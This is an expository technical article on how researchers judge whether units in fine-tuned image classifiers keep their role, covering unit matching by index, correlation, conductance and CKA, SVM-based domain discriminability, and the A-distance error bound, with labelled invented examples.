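# Domain-invariant features in fine-tuned image classifiers

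## Fine-tuning, units, and four meanings of "the same role"

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bicycle" or "file cabinet". Since about 2012, nearly all the good ones have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. Training a network from scratch takes many pictures and a lot of computing, so practitioners often start with a network already trained on a large collection and train it further on their own smaller collection. This further training is called fine-tuning.

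A trained network contains hundreds or thousands of internal detectors. Some respond to edges or textures, and others to objects. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found detectors for buses, aeroplanes and dogs. Fine-tuning may leave a detector unchanged, shift it slightly, or make it respond to something else. Researchers look for the detectors that stay the same because these are the obvious candidates for the knowledge that carries over from the old images to the new ones. They are usually called domain-invariant features, but people use that term, and the phrase "the same role", for several claims that need different evidence.

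### What a convolutional classifier computes

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional network processes the grid with filters, which are small blocks of weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, and adds up the products. It then moves the filter one step along and repeats. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, has a small example. The picture is 3 by 3 and holds the numbers 0 to 8 in reading order, and the filter is 2 by 2 and holds 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the upper-left corner the filter covers 0, 1, 3 and 4, which gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×4 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43.

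A filter's weights determine what it responds to. The same chapter gives the example of a filter with two weights, 1 and −1, side by side, which subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. On a picture of a black vertical band against white, the output is 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 everywhere else. If the picture is turned on its side, the output is 0 everywhere. The filter therefore detects vertical edges. A model can learn such weights without anyone designing them. In the chapter's example, ten rounds of training, starting from random weights, produce 1.04 and −0.93.

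Real filters are larger, and there are many of them. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), uses a picture of 32 by 32 pixels and a filter of 5 by 5 by 3, where the 3 stands for the colours. At each position, the network does 75 multiplications and adds up the results plus a constant to get a single number. The filter fits into 28 by 28 positions, so the result is a 28-by-28 grid that shows where the filter's pattern occurs and how strongly. Six filters give six grids, which are the channels of the layer's output. Each channel is usually called an activation map (Fleuret, *Convolutions*). Filters in the next layer run over all six channels at once, so they can respond to combinations of patterns. Between layers, the network typically sets negative numbers to zero. At some points it also shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest number in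 each small block, which is called pooling.

The receptive field of a number in some layer is the part of the picture that can affect it. With filters K pixels wide and no pooling, the receptive field after L layers is 1 + L(K − 1) pixels wide, so with filters 5 pixels wide it is 5 pixels wide after one layer and 13 after three. Pooling makes it grow faster. Receptive fields in early layers cover too little of the picture for those layers to detect much beyond edges and colour contrasts, while deeper layers tend to respond to larger structures, such as the eyes and letters that Li and colleagues give as examples.

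The final layer turns activations into class scores. For each class, it multiplies every input by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The class with the highest score is the answer. Suppose a channel responds to wheels, its strongest activation on some picture is 8, and the final layer gives it a weight of 0.5 for "bicycle". The channel then adds 4 to the bicycle score. With a weight of 0, it would add nothing, however reliably it detected wheels. In AlexNet, the 2012 network on which much of the research on single detectors is based, there are a few more layers between the last convolutional channels and the scores, but a channel can still have no effect on the answer.

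In a convolutional network, a unit is one channel, meaning a filter and the activation map it produces. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units.

### Units in a vision transformer

According to Li and colleagues, the vision transformer has taken over in computer vision since 2021. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. The network cuts a picture into square patches, for instance of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers (768 of them in the version called ViT-Base). It adds one more list, the class token, from which the final layer computes the class scores. In every layer, an attention step mixes information between patches, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each patch's list separately. Attention can connect patches however far apart they are, so there is no receptive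 field that widens slowly with depth.

A unit in this design is one neuron of an MLP. ViT-Base has 3,072 in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in all. Each neuron computes a number for every patch, so its outputs can be arranged as a coarse map of the picture, 14 by 14 if the picture is 224 pixels on a side. The map's resemblance to an activation map can mislead, because attention has already brought in information from other patches. A high number at one patch therefore does not show that the thing the neuron detects is in that patch.

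### Domains, tasks and what fine-tuning copies

*A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) defines a domain as a feature space together with a probability distribution over it, meaning which inputs are possible and how often each kind occurs. It defines a task as a list of labels plus a function that assigns them. *A Visual Analytics Framework for Explaining and Diagnosing Transfer Learning Processes* (Ma, Fan and colleagues, 2020) uses the same definitions, and its case study of bicycles is one of the closest looks at single units. With photographs, the feature space rarely changes, so domains usually differ in their distributions. For example, shop catalogues show bicycles mostly from the side, whereas webcams show them from all angles.

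Terminology varies somewhat. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) counts the labels as part of the domain, and reserves "domain adaptation" for cases where the labels stay the same and only the distribution changes. The distinction matters for a wheel detector, because a wheel is still evidence for "bicycle" if the second dataset has the same labels as the first. If the second dataset is about recognising places, it has no "bicycle" label, and a wheel may be evidence for "street" or for no label.

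Fine-tuning itself is a short recipe, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Fine-Tuning* sets out in four steps:

1. Train a network on the first dataset. This is the source network.
2. Copy its design and all its weights, except those of the final layer.
3. Attach a new final layer with random weights and one output for each class in the second dataset.
4. Train the whole thing on the second dataset. The result is the target network.

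The textbook's code sets the learning rate for the new layer ten times as high as for the copied layers, on the grounds that the copied weights are already good and need only small corrections. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tune their transformers in much the same way, with a new final layer initialized to zeros.

Some studies keep the copied layers fixed, or "frozen", instead of fine-tuning them. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) compares the two approaches, and calls the source network the "base network". Freezing is common when the second dataset is small, because a large network trained on few pictures easily overfits. A unit in a frozen stack of layers responds to any given picture exactly as it did before, but the layers above the stack are new, so the unit's response may now push the output towards quite different answers.

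Four datasets recur in this research. ImageNet has 1,281,167 labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly of objects. One common version of Places has 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Office-31 has images of 31 categories of everyday objects, including 2,817 from Amazon product pages and 795 from webcams. CheXpert is a large set of chest X-rays labelled with medical findings.

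Because fine-tuning begins with a copy of the source network, every unit keeps its index, its number within the layer. Unit 15 of the target network started with the weights of unit 15 of the source network, which makes a before-and-after comparison possible. Two networks that began from different random weights have no such correspondence between indices. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that shuffling the units of a layer, and the next layer's incoming weights to match, produces a network that computes exactly the same function. A layer of 256 units has 256! (256 × 255 × … × 1) such orderings, and training does not favor any one of them.

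A unit's index shows only where the unit came from. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on Places, unit 15 of the last convolutional layer went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. By their labelling method, 139 of the layer's 256 units kept their concept. Ma and colleagues found a different kind of mismatch in a network they had fine-tuned from one set of digit images to another. The source neuron most similar to neuron 245 in the target network's seventh layer was neuron 54.

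### Four claims

A unit's role consists of what it responds to and how its response affects the network's output. A unit has kept its role if both are the same in the source and target networks by some stated test. But writers who say that a unit "plays the same role" or "transfers" may mean any of four things.

The narrowest claim is that the unit detects the same thing in both networks. We can check this by running the same pictures through the source and target networks and comparing the unit's responses. This comparison does not depend on the final layer.

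A claim about distribution concerns one network's responses to two datasets. A unit is domain-invariant if its responses are distributed in about the same way on the old pictures as on the new. Ma and colleagues use a measure of this kind in the target network. In their bicycle study, units for handlebars and frames scored as more invariant on it than units that seem to respond to tyres.

Reliance means that the target network's answers depend on the unit. The natural check is ablation, which means switching the unit off and counting the new mistakes. An inherited wheel detector can remain intact in the network without affecting any answer.

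The last meaning is benefit, the claim that the target network does better because it inherited the unit. Practitioners mostly care about this claim, but examining the target network alone can't settle it, because it depends on how the network would have done without the inherited unit. The usual comparison is a from-scratch control, a network of the same design trained on the second dataset from random weights. "Better" can mean more accurate or faster to train. Zhou and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks reached almost the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch, but sooner, and they attributed the faster training to feature reuse. On that evidence, inheritance saved training time but did little for final accuracy.

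### A wheel detector with invented numbers

Suppose a source network trained on catalogue photographs has a wheel detector, and somebody fine-tunes the network on webcam photographs with the same classes. In a sample of 100 pictures from each dataset, wheels appear in 60 of the catalogue pictures and 10 of the webcam pictures.

In both networks the unit's strongest activation is 8 on any picture with a wheel and 1 on any picture without, so the claim about detection holds. The claim about distribution fails because wheels are more common in the catalogue pictures, even though the unit detects them equally well in both datasets. In the target network the unit's average over the catalogue pictures is (60×8 + 40×1)/100 = 5.2, and over the webcam pictures it is (10×8 + 90×1)/100 = 1.7. Someone who guessed from the activation alone, choosing "catalogue" at 8 and "webcam" at 1, would be right for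 150 of the 200 pictures.

The target network labels 90 of the 100 webcam pictures correctly, but only 84 with the unit switched off, so it relies on the unit. A control network trained from scratch also labels 90 correctly, perhaps because it learned its own wheel detector or uses some other cue. Inheriting the unit therefore did not improve accuracy.

Slightly different numbers give other combinations:

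| Version of the example | Detects wheels in both networks? | Average response, catalogue / webcam | Correct out of 100, unit on / off | Correct out of 100, from-scratch control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | yes | 5.2 / 1.7 | 90 / 84 | 90 |
| Wheels in 30 pictures of each dataset | yes | 3.1 / 3.1 | 90 / 84 | 90 |
| Final layer uses a spoke detector instead | yes | 5.2 / 1.7 | 90 / 90 | 90 |
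| Unit now detects clock faces, in 20 pictures of each dataset | no | 2.4 / 2.4 | 90 / 84 | 85 |

If wheels are equally common in both datasets, the unit becomes domain-invariant even though none of its weights have changed. If the network relies on a spoke detector instead, the wheel detector persists, but removing it would make no difference. The clock-face case is a problem for anyone who treats invariance as a sign that a unit has kept its role. The unit has lost its old role, yet its responses are distributed alike on both datasets and the target network relies on it. That network also classifies five more pictures correctly than its from-scratch control, possibly because the old filter for round things was a good starting point.

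Even those five pictures can't be attributed to this unit alone. The control differs from the target network in every copied weight, so the gap measures the combined effect of all of them. To measure this unit's contribution, an experimenter would have to copy every weight except the unit's, start the unit's weights from random values, and fine-tune again.

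## Matching units between the source and the target network

To judge whether a target unit kept its role, we have to decide which source unit to compare it with. The choice can change the conclusion, because a target unit may differ greatly from the source unit with the same index but closely match another.

### Matching by index

The simplest rule pairs each unit in the source network with the unit at the same position in the target network. It relies on the target having started as a copy of the source and on fine-tuning having moved the weights only a short way. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) measured this movement in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* They fine-tuned ImageNet networks on CheXpert and on photographs, clip art and quick drawings from DomainNet, then computed the Euclidean distance between sets of weights. After training on the photographs, the fine-tuned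 network was 165 from its source, and a network trained from scratch was 797 away. On CheXpert, the distances were 237 and 598.

In one experiment, two networks fine-tuned from the same source had their weights blended in varying proportions, and performance did not dip at any of them. If the networks had their units in different orders, performance would normally drop, because averaging a filter that detects wheels with one that detects sky produces a filter that detects neither. So fine-tuning probably leaves most units roughly where they were in the source network.

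These measurements cover whole networks, though, and a few units can change completely even when the total distance is short. The white-dog detector that Zhou and colleagues saw turn into a waterfall detector kept the same index throughout. Matching by index is the right way to find out what became of a particular unit, but it doesn't show whether another unit now detects what that unit used to detect.

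### Matching by activation

To find the target unit that now responds most like a given source unit, researchers run the same images through both networks and correlate the activations. If a and b are the two units' activations at the same image and position, the correlation is

r = mean of (a − ā)(b − b̄) / (sₐ s_b)

where ā and b̄ are the averages and sₐ and s_b the standard deviations. A value of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

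Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) chose correlation in *Convergent Learning* because it ignores scale. For example, a unit that outputs 0, 2 and 4 on three images correlates perfectly with one that outputs 0, 20 and 40. This is also a drawback for our purposes, because if fine-tuning made a unit respond ten times as strongly, its effect on the class scores could change a great deal while the correlation stayed at 1.

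We still need a rule for choosing matches from the table of correlations. In this invented example, source units 1 and 2 both detect wheels, and source unit 3 detects saddles. The target network has one wheel detector (X), one saddle detector (Y) and one unit that does something new (Z).

| | Target X | Target Y | Target Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 (wheels) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Source 2 (wheels) | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
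| Source 3 (saddles) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Best match takes the highest number in each row, so units 1 and 2 both go to X and unit 3 goes to Y. One-to-one assignment uses every target unit exactly once and picks the pairing with the largest total, which here is 1–X, 2–Z and 3–Y, with a total of 0.90 + 0.15 + 0.80 = 1.85. Source unit 2 is therefore matched to a unit it barely resembles, and anyone who reads only the assignment will conclude that the target network has lost a wheel detector. Li and colleagues suspected the same cause when they saw the two rules disagree in real networks. One network might use six filters for faces where another uses five, which leaves the sixth without a counterpart.

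One-to-one assignment also has the odd property that a unit's partner depends on the other units. If the correlation between source unit 1 and Z were 0.60 instead of 0.10, the best total would be 2.25, from 1–Z, 2–X and 3–Y. Unit 1 would no longer be matched with X, even though their correlation of 0.90 would still be the highest in the table.

A stricter rule keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. In both versions of the example, it keeps 1–X and 3–Y and leaves source unit 2 and Z unmatched. "Unmatched" is a reasonable description of Z, but the result doesn't show that X responds very much like source unit 2 as well.

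### Matching by contribution to the answer

Correlated activations show that two units respond to similar things. A role also includes a unit's effect on the output, and Ma and colleagues match units on that. They use an attribution called layer conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) introduced in *How Important Is a Neuron?*

The calculation starts from a baseline picture x′, such as an all-black one, and fades in the real picture x in small steps. At each step it multiplies the change in the unit's activation y by the sensitivity of the class score F to y at that moment. The conductance is the sum of these products:

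Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Here i indexes the numbers that make up the picture, α is the fraction faded in, and both derivatives are taken at the partly faded-in picture x′ + α(x − x′). Summing (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(∂y/∂xᵢ) over i gives dy/dα, the rate at which y changes as α grows, so the formula simplifies to ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(dy/dα) dα. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) uses this kind of equivalence to compute conductance with less computation.

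Fading the picture in matters because class scores level off. Suppose a unit's activation climbs from 0 to 2 along the path, and the score rises with it until both reach 1, then stays there. At the finished picture, a small change in the unit doesn't affect the score, so a measure based on sensitivity at that point would give the unit 0. Its conductance is 1, the full rise it caused. Conductance can also be negative, for a unit that pushes the score down. Within one layer, the conductances add up to the difference between the scores for the picture and the baseline.

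Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 ImageNet images, using a network with 5,484 filters. For each image, they switched off the ten top-ranked filters one at a time and recorded the drop in the predicted class's score. The correlation with that drop was 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. Activation multiplied by the gradient at the input image reached 0.92, but they point out that removing filters one at a time resembles taking a gradient, which favours that measure. On average, switching off 3.7 of the highest-conductance filters was enough to change the predicted class.

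Ma and colleagues use conductance to pick out each layer's important units:

1. Take all M images of one class, such as "bicycle", from the target dataset.
2. Compute every unit's conductance on every image. For a convolutional unit the result is a map, of which they keep only the largest value. Each unit now has a list of M numbers, its attribution vector.
3. Within each image, rank the layer's units from the smallest value to the largest. Tied units share the average rank.
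4. Add up each unit's ranks over the M images and keep the 10% of units with the largest sums.

Ranking prevents a single image from determining which units are selected. Suppose a layer has four units, and one of them has a conductance of 9.0 on the first of three images and 0.1, the lowest value in the layer, on the other two. Its ranks are 4, 1 and 1, for a sum of 6. A unit with conductances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 might have ranks 3, 4 and 4, for a sum of 11. The second unit places higher although its total conductance is far smaller. However, a unit that matters greatly for only a few unusual bicycles will probably miss the top 10%.

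They apply this procedure to the source and the target network separately, with target images both times. To compare a source unit with a target unit in the same layer, they take the cosine of the two attribution vectors:

cos(a, b) = Σ aₚbₚ / (√Σaₚ² · √Σbₚ²)

where p runs over the images. The cosine is 1 if one vector is a positive multiple of the other. Unlike correlation, it does not subtract the averages first, and with images of a single class this can inflate the similarity. Take the attribution vectors (5, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 5). Their cosine is 0.99, but their correlation is −0.5, because each unit contributes most on the picture where the other does not. Any two units that help steadily with every bicycle will score close to 1, even if one detects wheels and the other handlebars. Keeping only the largest value of each map makes this worse, since it throws away the positions that could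 tell a wheel from a handlebar.

The method also needs both networks to have a score for the same class. They do in the two case studies by Ma and colleagues, on bicycles and digits, because the labels stay the same. If a network trained on ImageNet were fine-tuned on chest X-rays, the two networks would have no classes in common unless someone attached a new final layer to the source network.

### Deciding that a connection was inherited

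Once units are matched, we can check whether the links between them survived too. A layer of 384 units and one of 256 have 98,304 links between them, so Ma and colleagues first narrow these down. For each image of the chosen class, they measure how active each link is by applying its weights to the lower unit's activations. They mark the most active links with a 1 and all others with a 0, then add up each link's marks over the images. They treat the links with the highest totals as the important ones.

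Each important link in the target network runs from a unit n₁ to a unit n₂ in the next layer. The procedure finds the source unit most similar to each. If the link between these two source units is on the source network's list of important links, the target link counts as inherited.

The word "inherited" overstates what this test shows. The test finds a link that does a similar job in the source network, but the target link's weights may not have come from that link. Target neuron 245 in the digit network, for example, did not get its weights from its closest match, source neuron 54. A link that fine-tuning hardly changed can also fail the test if one end resembles some other source unit more closely. Errors compound because both ends have to match correctly. If each match were right 80% of the time, independently, both would be right only 64% of the time. A minimum similarity would make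 the test safer, since every unit has a closest match, however poor. Comparing the weights at the same indices before and after fine-tuning would show whether the original weights survived.

### Scores for whole layers

Many studies skip individual units and give a single similarity score for a layer. A common choice is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Put the source layer's activations in a table X, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. Do the same for the target layer to get Y. The basic version of the score is

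CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. To get the top line, multiply the activations of one source unit and one target unit image by image, add up the products and square the result, then sum over all pairs of units. The same score comes out of a comparison between images: list how similar each pair of images is according to each network, and measure how well the two lists agree. The score runs from 0 to 1.

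The numerator of CKA sums over all pairs of units, so CKA doesn't show which source unit matches which target unit. Shuffling the columns of Y doesn't change CKA, and neither does rotating Y, which replaces units with mixtures of units. Suppose a source layer has one wheel unit and one frame unit, uncorrelated and with equal variance. In the target layer, one unit computes (wheel + frame)/√2 and the other (wheel − frame)/√2. CKA is exactly 1, although no target unit detects wheels alone and every correlation between a source and a target unit is 0.71 or −0.71. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this invariance because the order of units is arbitrary in networks trained separately, but it means CKA can't replace a unit-by-unit comparison.

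Strongly varying units also dominate the score. If a network had 100 uncorrelated units, one with variance 100 and the rest with variance 1, and fine-tuning replaced the 99 low-variance units with unrelated ones of the same variance, CKA would still be 10,000/10,099, or 0.99. Real measurements have the same problem. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows that when one direction of variation changes, the change in CKA scales with the square of that direction's variance. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a test in which researchers deleted directions of variation from a network's activations, and CKA still indicated high similarity after accuracy had dropped by more than 15 percent. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) counts this insensitivity as a failure.

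CKA can also err in the other direction. The survey reports that researchers pushed the scores between layers to values chosen in advance while hardly changing the network's behaviour. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), stretching the distances between images can change the score even if their order stays the same. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) compared several variants of CKA on the same data and found that the choice of variant affects the result.

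One alternative is model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another to test whether the hybrid still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA can deviate considerably from stitching results. CKA is still useful for comparing the layers of a fine-tuned network with those of its source, as Neyshabur and colleagues do. However, a value such as 0.6 has no obvious meaning.

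### Matches between networks with no shared history

If a target unit correlates at 0.8 with a source unit, it is tempting to credit fine-tuning with having preserved it. But networks that have never exchanged a weight also have similar units. Li and colleagues trained four networks of the AlexNet type on ImageNet from different random weights. All four were right on about 59% of validation images. For each unit in one network, they looked for its best match in the same layer of another, using the whole validation set:

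| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 | Units with a match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 83% |
| 2 | 37% | 63% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 4 | 92% | 8% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% |

Separately trained networks can learn similar units, which Li and colleagues call convergent learning. After fine-tuning, a first-layer unit that matches a source unit with a correlation of 0.5 is weak evidence of inheritance, since five in six would have such a match anyway. In the fourth layer, a match like this is much harder to explain without a shared history. These rates come from networks trained on the same dataset, so they may not apply when the source and target networks were trained on different data. The from-scratch control is a better baseline. An experimenter can match it to the source network with the same images and the same rule, then attribute to inheritance only the matches that the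 fine-tuned network has beyond the number found for the control.

Even networks with different designs and training goals can contain similar units. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), by Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, compares classifiers, networks trained without labels, and image generators. The procedure feeds 1,600 generated images to the other networks, resizes the activation maps to a common grid, and correlates every unit of a generator with every unit of another network, across all layers. It keeps a pair if each unit is among the other's five most correlated units. About 50 shared concepts typically remain, including heads, hands, contours and shading.

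*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), the most recent work of this kind, covers much larger transformers and keeps a pair of neurons only if each is the other's best match. The number of such pairs grows more slowly than the number of neurons, roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60%. In one comparison of language models that differed only in their random seed, 517 of 3,072 neurons (17%) had a match in the smallest pair of models, and 5,178 of 98,304 (5%) in the largest. DINOv3, an image network whose training constrains its intermediate layers, did not follow this trend.

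Dravid and colleagues also measured how many matches the procedure produces by accident. When they scrambled the order of one network's activations, so that the correlations compared different inputs, about 20 to 100 pairs still passed. Untrained networks also gave few matches. These controls help estimate how many matches are accidental, but they can't separate inheritance from convergence, because neither scrambled nor untrained networks have learned from matching data. A study of fine-tuning therefore also needs the from-scratch control.

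### Images, duplicates and split roles

Every method except matching by index depends on the choice of images. If every image shows a whole bicycle, a wheel detector and a spoke detector are nearly impossible to tell apart. Ma and colleagues use only target images, so their similarities can't show whether two units would also agree on the source dataset. Dravid and colleagues tested how much the choice matters by matching two vision transformers on real and on generated images. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated ones yielded 93% as many matches as the real ones, and the overlap between the two sets of matched neurons was about 0.8, where 1 means identical sets. For layer scores, how well similarities carry over from one dataset to another depends on the training objective, according to *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024).

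When the image set is small, the best of many correlations is high by chance. The webcam part of Office-31 has about 26 images per class. With one activation per image, comparing a unit with 256 unrelated candidates would typically give a best correlation of around 0.5. One remedy is to choose the matches on half the images and report their correlations on the other half.

Near-duplicate units make matches unstable. If two source units both detect wheels, slight changes during fine-tuning can change which of them a target unit resembles more. The best match then has a new index even though the units have barely changed, which could explain the pairing of neuron 245 with neuron 54. Reporting the similarity at the unit's own index alongside the best similarity helps identify such cases. *Rosetta Neurons* deals with duplicates by matching a network against itself and grouping the units that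 pair up, so that several edge detectors count as one concept.

Pairing units one to one will miss a role that is spread over several units. Li and colleagues looked for such cases by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in another, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Predicting a first-layer unit took an average of 4.7 of the other network's 96 units, and predicting a second-layer unit took 2.5 units. In the next three layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, so those units may have had either no counterpart or a more complicated one.

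Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, work out when single units should match. They assume that a few hidden variables determine both the image and its label. If a layer has at least as many units as there are relevant variables, the best possible classifier recovers those variables, but generally only as mixtures. Their proof that each unit represents one variable needs further conditions, including exactly as many units as variables, activations that are never negative, and a pressure to keep activations small. Two networks that meet those conditions would match one to one, apart from order and scale. Otherwise, each may mix the variables differently, and sparse features are one attempt to undo the mixing. A fine-tuned network's units are more likely to match the source's than an independently trained network's are, because fine-tuning starts from the source's mixtures. How long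 the network keeps those mixtures depends on how far training moves the weights.

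## Testing whether a unit responds differently to two datasets

A unit with a close match in the source network may still behave differently on the two datasets. For example, a wheel detector might contribute a lot to the "bicycle" score on catalogue photographs taken from the side, but much less on webcam pictures taken from above. Ma and colleagues measure this with a score they call domain discriminability, which is how much the unit contributes to a simple classifier that predicts which dataset an image came from. A low score is supposed to indicate a domain-invariant unit. The score is easy to compute, but a unit can score low for several reasons unrelated to invariance.

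### Guessing the dataset from the attributions

The procedure looks only at the target network:

1. Choose a layer and a class, such as "bicycle", and keep only the layer's important units.
2. Take images of that class from both datasets and compute each unit's conductance, its contribution to the class score, on each image. Stack the results in a table with one row per image and one column per unit.
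3. Label each row with the dataset its image came from.
4. Train a linear support vector machine (SVM) to predict the label from the row, using ten-fold cross-validation.
5. Take the SVM's weight for each column as that unit's domain discriminability.

A linear SVM multiplies each attribution by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant b. A positive total means one dataset and a negative total the other. Training minimises

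½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))

where zᵢ is the row for image i, and yᵢ is 1 for a target image and −1 for a source image. The sum penalises rows that fall on the wrong side of zero or too close to it. The term ½‖w‖², half the sum of the squared weights, favours small weights. This preference is called regularisation, and C sets how much the errors count against it.

In ten-fold cross-validation, the SVM trains on nine tenths of the rows and predicts the rest, repeating this ten times so that each row is tested once. If the test accuracy is no better than chance, the SVM's weights are mostly noise. The ten rounds produce ten sets of weights, and Ma and colleagues don't specify how to combine them, but averaging would be natural.

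Here is an invented example with three units and four pictures of bicycles.

| Picture | Saddle unit | Wheel unit | Carpet unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Catalogue 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Webcam 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Webcam 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

If C is large, the SVM learns weights of 0 for the saddle unit, −0.8 for the wheel unit and 0.4 for the carpet unit, with b = 1. The catalogue pictures then score −0.8×3 + 0.4×1 + 1 = −1, and the webcam pictures score −0.8×1 + 0.4×2 + 1 = 1. The wheel unit alone could separate the datasets with a weight of −1, but using both units gives a smaller sum of squared weights, 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.8 instead of 1.

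The wheel unit is the most informative about which dataset an image came from, yet it has the lowest signed weight of the three. Sorting by signed weight would put the carpet unit at the top and the wheel unit at the bottom, as if the wheel unit were the most invariant. Swapping the labels, so that catalogue pictures counted as 1, would reverse the order. The algorithm of Ma and colleagues uses the SVM's weights without taking absolute values. Their interface draws discriminability as the length of an axis, which suggests that magnitude matters, but it also has a list of units that can be sorted in either direction. The sensible reading is that units should be ranked by absolute weight, with the invariant ones near zero.

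### The A-distance and the bound on target error

The idea of comparing two datasets by training a classifier to tell them apart is older than this research on single units. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues used it in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, where they measured the difference between two distributions D and D′ by the A-distance:

d(D, D′) = 2 · max over A of |Pr_D(A) − Pr_D′(A)|

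Each A is a set of inputs that some classifier of a chosen type, such as a linear one, can separate from all other inputs. The A-distance is twice the largest difference between the fraction of one dataset that falls in such a set and the fraction of the other that does.

To see what this has to do with classification error, take equally many pictures from both datasets and guess "source" whenever a picture falls in A. The guess is wrong for the source pictures outside A and the target pictures inside it, so the error is ½[1 − Pr_S(A) + Pr_T(A)]. Rearranging gives Pr_S(A) − Pr_T(A) = 1 − 2 × error, and for the best classifier the A-distance is therefore

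2(1 − 2 × error).

The A-distance is 0 if the best classifier does no better than chance at telling the two datasets apart, and 2 if it never errs. The wheel detector fired on 60 of 100 catalogue pictures and 10 of 100 webcam pictures, so a classifier that labels a picture "catalogue" whenever the detector fires is right on 150 of the 200. Its error is 0.25, which gives an A-distance of 1. This equals twice the gap between the two firing rates, 0.6 and 0.1.

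In practice, researchers train a linear SVM on part of the mixed pictures and put its error on the rest into the formula, as *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (2014) describes. The result is only approximate, because the SVM may miss a difference that a better linear classifier would find. Ben-David and colleagues point out that finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard. Unequal sample sizes also distort the result. The Amazon part of Office-31 has about 91 pictures per class and the webcam part about 26. A classifier that labeled every picture "Amazon" would have an error of 0.22, which would give an A-distance of 1.1 without using any information from the pictures. Calculating the error rate separately for each dataset and averaging the two corrects this.

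The reason to care about the A-distance is a bound on how badly a classifier can do on a new dataset. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) give the standard version in *A theory of learning from different domains*:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

Here h is the classifier, chosen from a set H of possible classifiers. ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its error rates on the source and target datasets. The divergence d_HΔH is an A-distance computed over the sets of inputs on which two classifiers from H give different answers. λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in H is good on both datasets, so training on the source can't be expected to produce one.

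The proof compares h with h*, the classifier that achieves λ. Suppose h is wrong on 5% of source pictures, and h* is wrong on 2% of each dataset, so λ is 0.04. On the source pictures, h and h* disagree on at most 7%, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. If ½ d_HΔH is 0.10, their disagreement rate on the target pictures is at most 10 percentage points higher, or 17%. Since h* is wrong on 2% of the target pictures, h is wrong on at most 19%. The formula gives the same total, 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.19.

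Estimating the divergence from samples adds a term to the bound for the uncertainty in the estimate. For linear classifiers on 40 units, with 1,000 images from each dataset and 95% confidence, this term is about 3.2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here. It is more useful as a guide to which factors matter than as a prediction of the error rate.

An experiment in the earlier paper shows that a low divergence doesn't guarantee a low error on new data. Ben-David and colleagues trained a program to label words as nouns, verbs and so on in financial news, then tested it on biomedical abstracts. With the original word features, the A-distance was 1.796 and the error on the abstracts was 25.3%. Random mixtures of those features made the two kinds of text hard to tell apart, with an A-distance of 0.223, but the error rose to 56.1% because the mixing also obscured much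 of the information the program needed to label words. Features chosen to behave similarly in both kinds of text had about the same A-distance, 0.211, but an error of only 21.6%.

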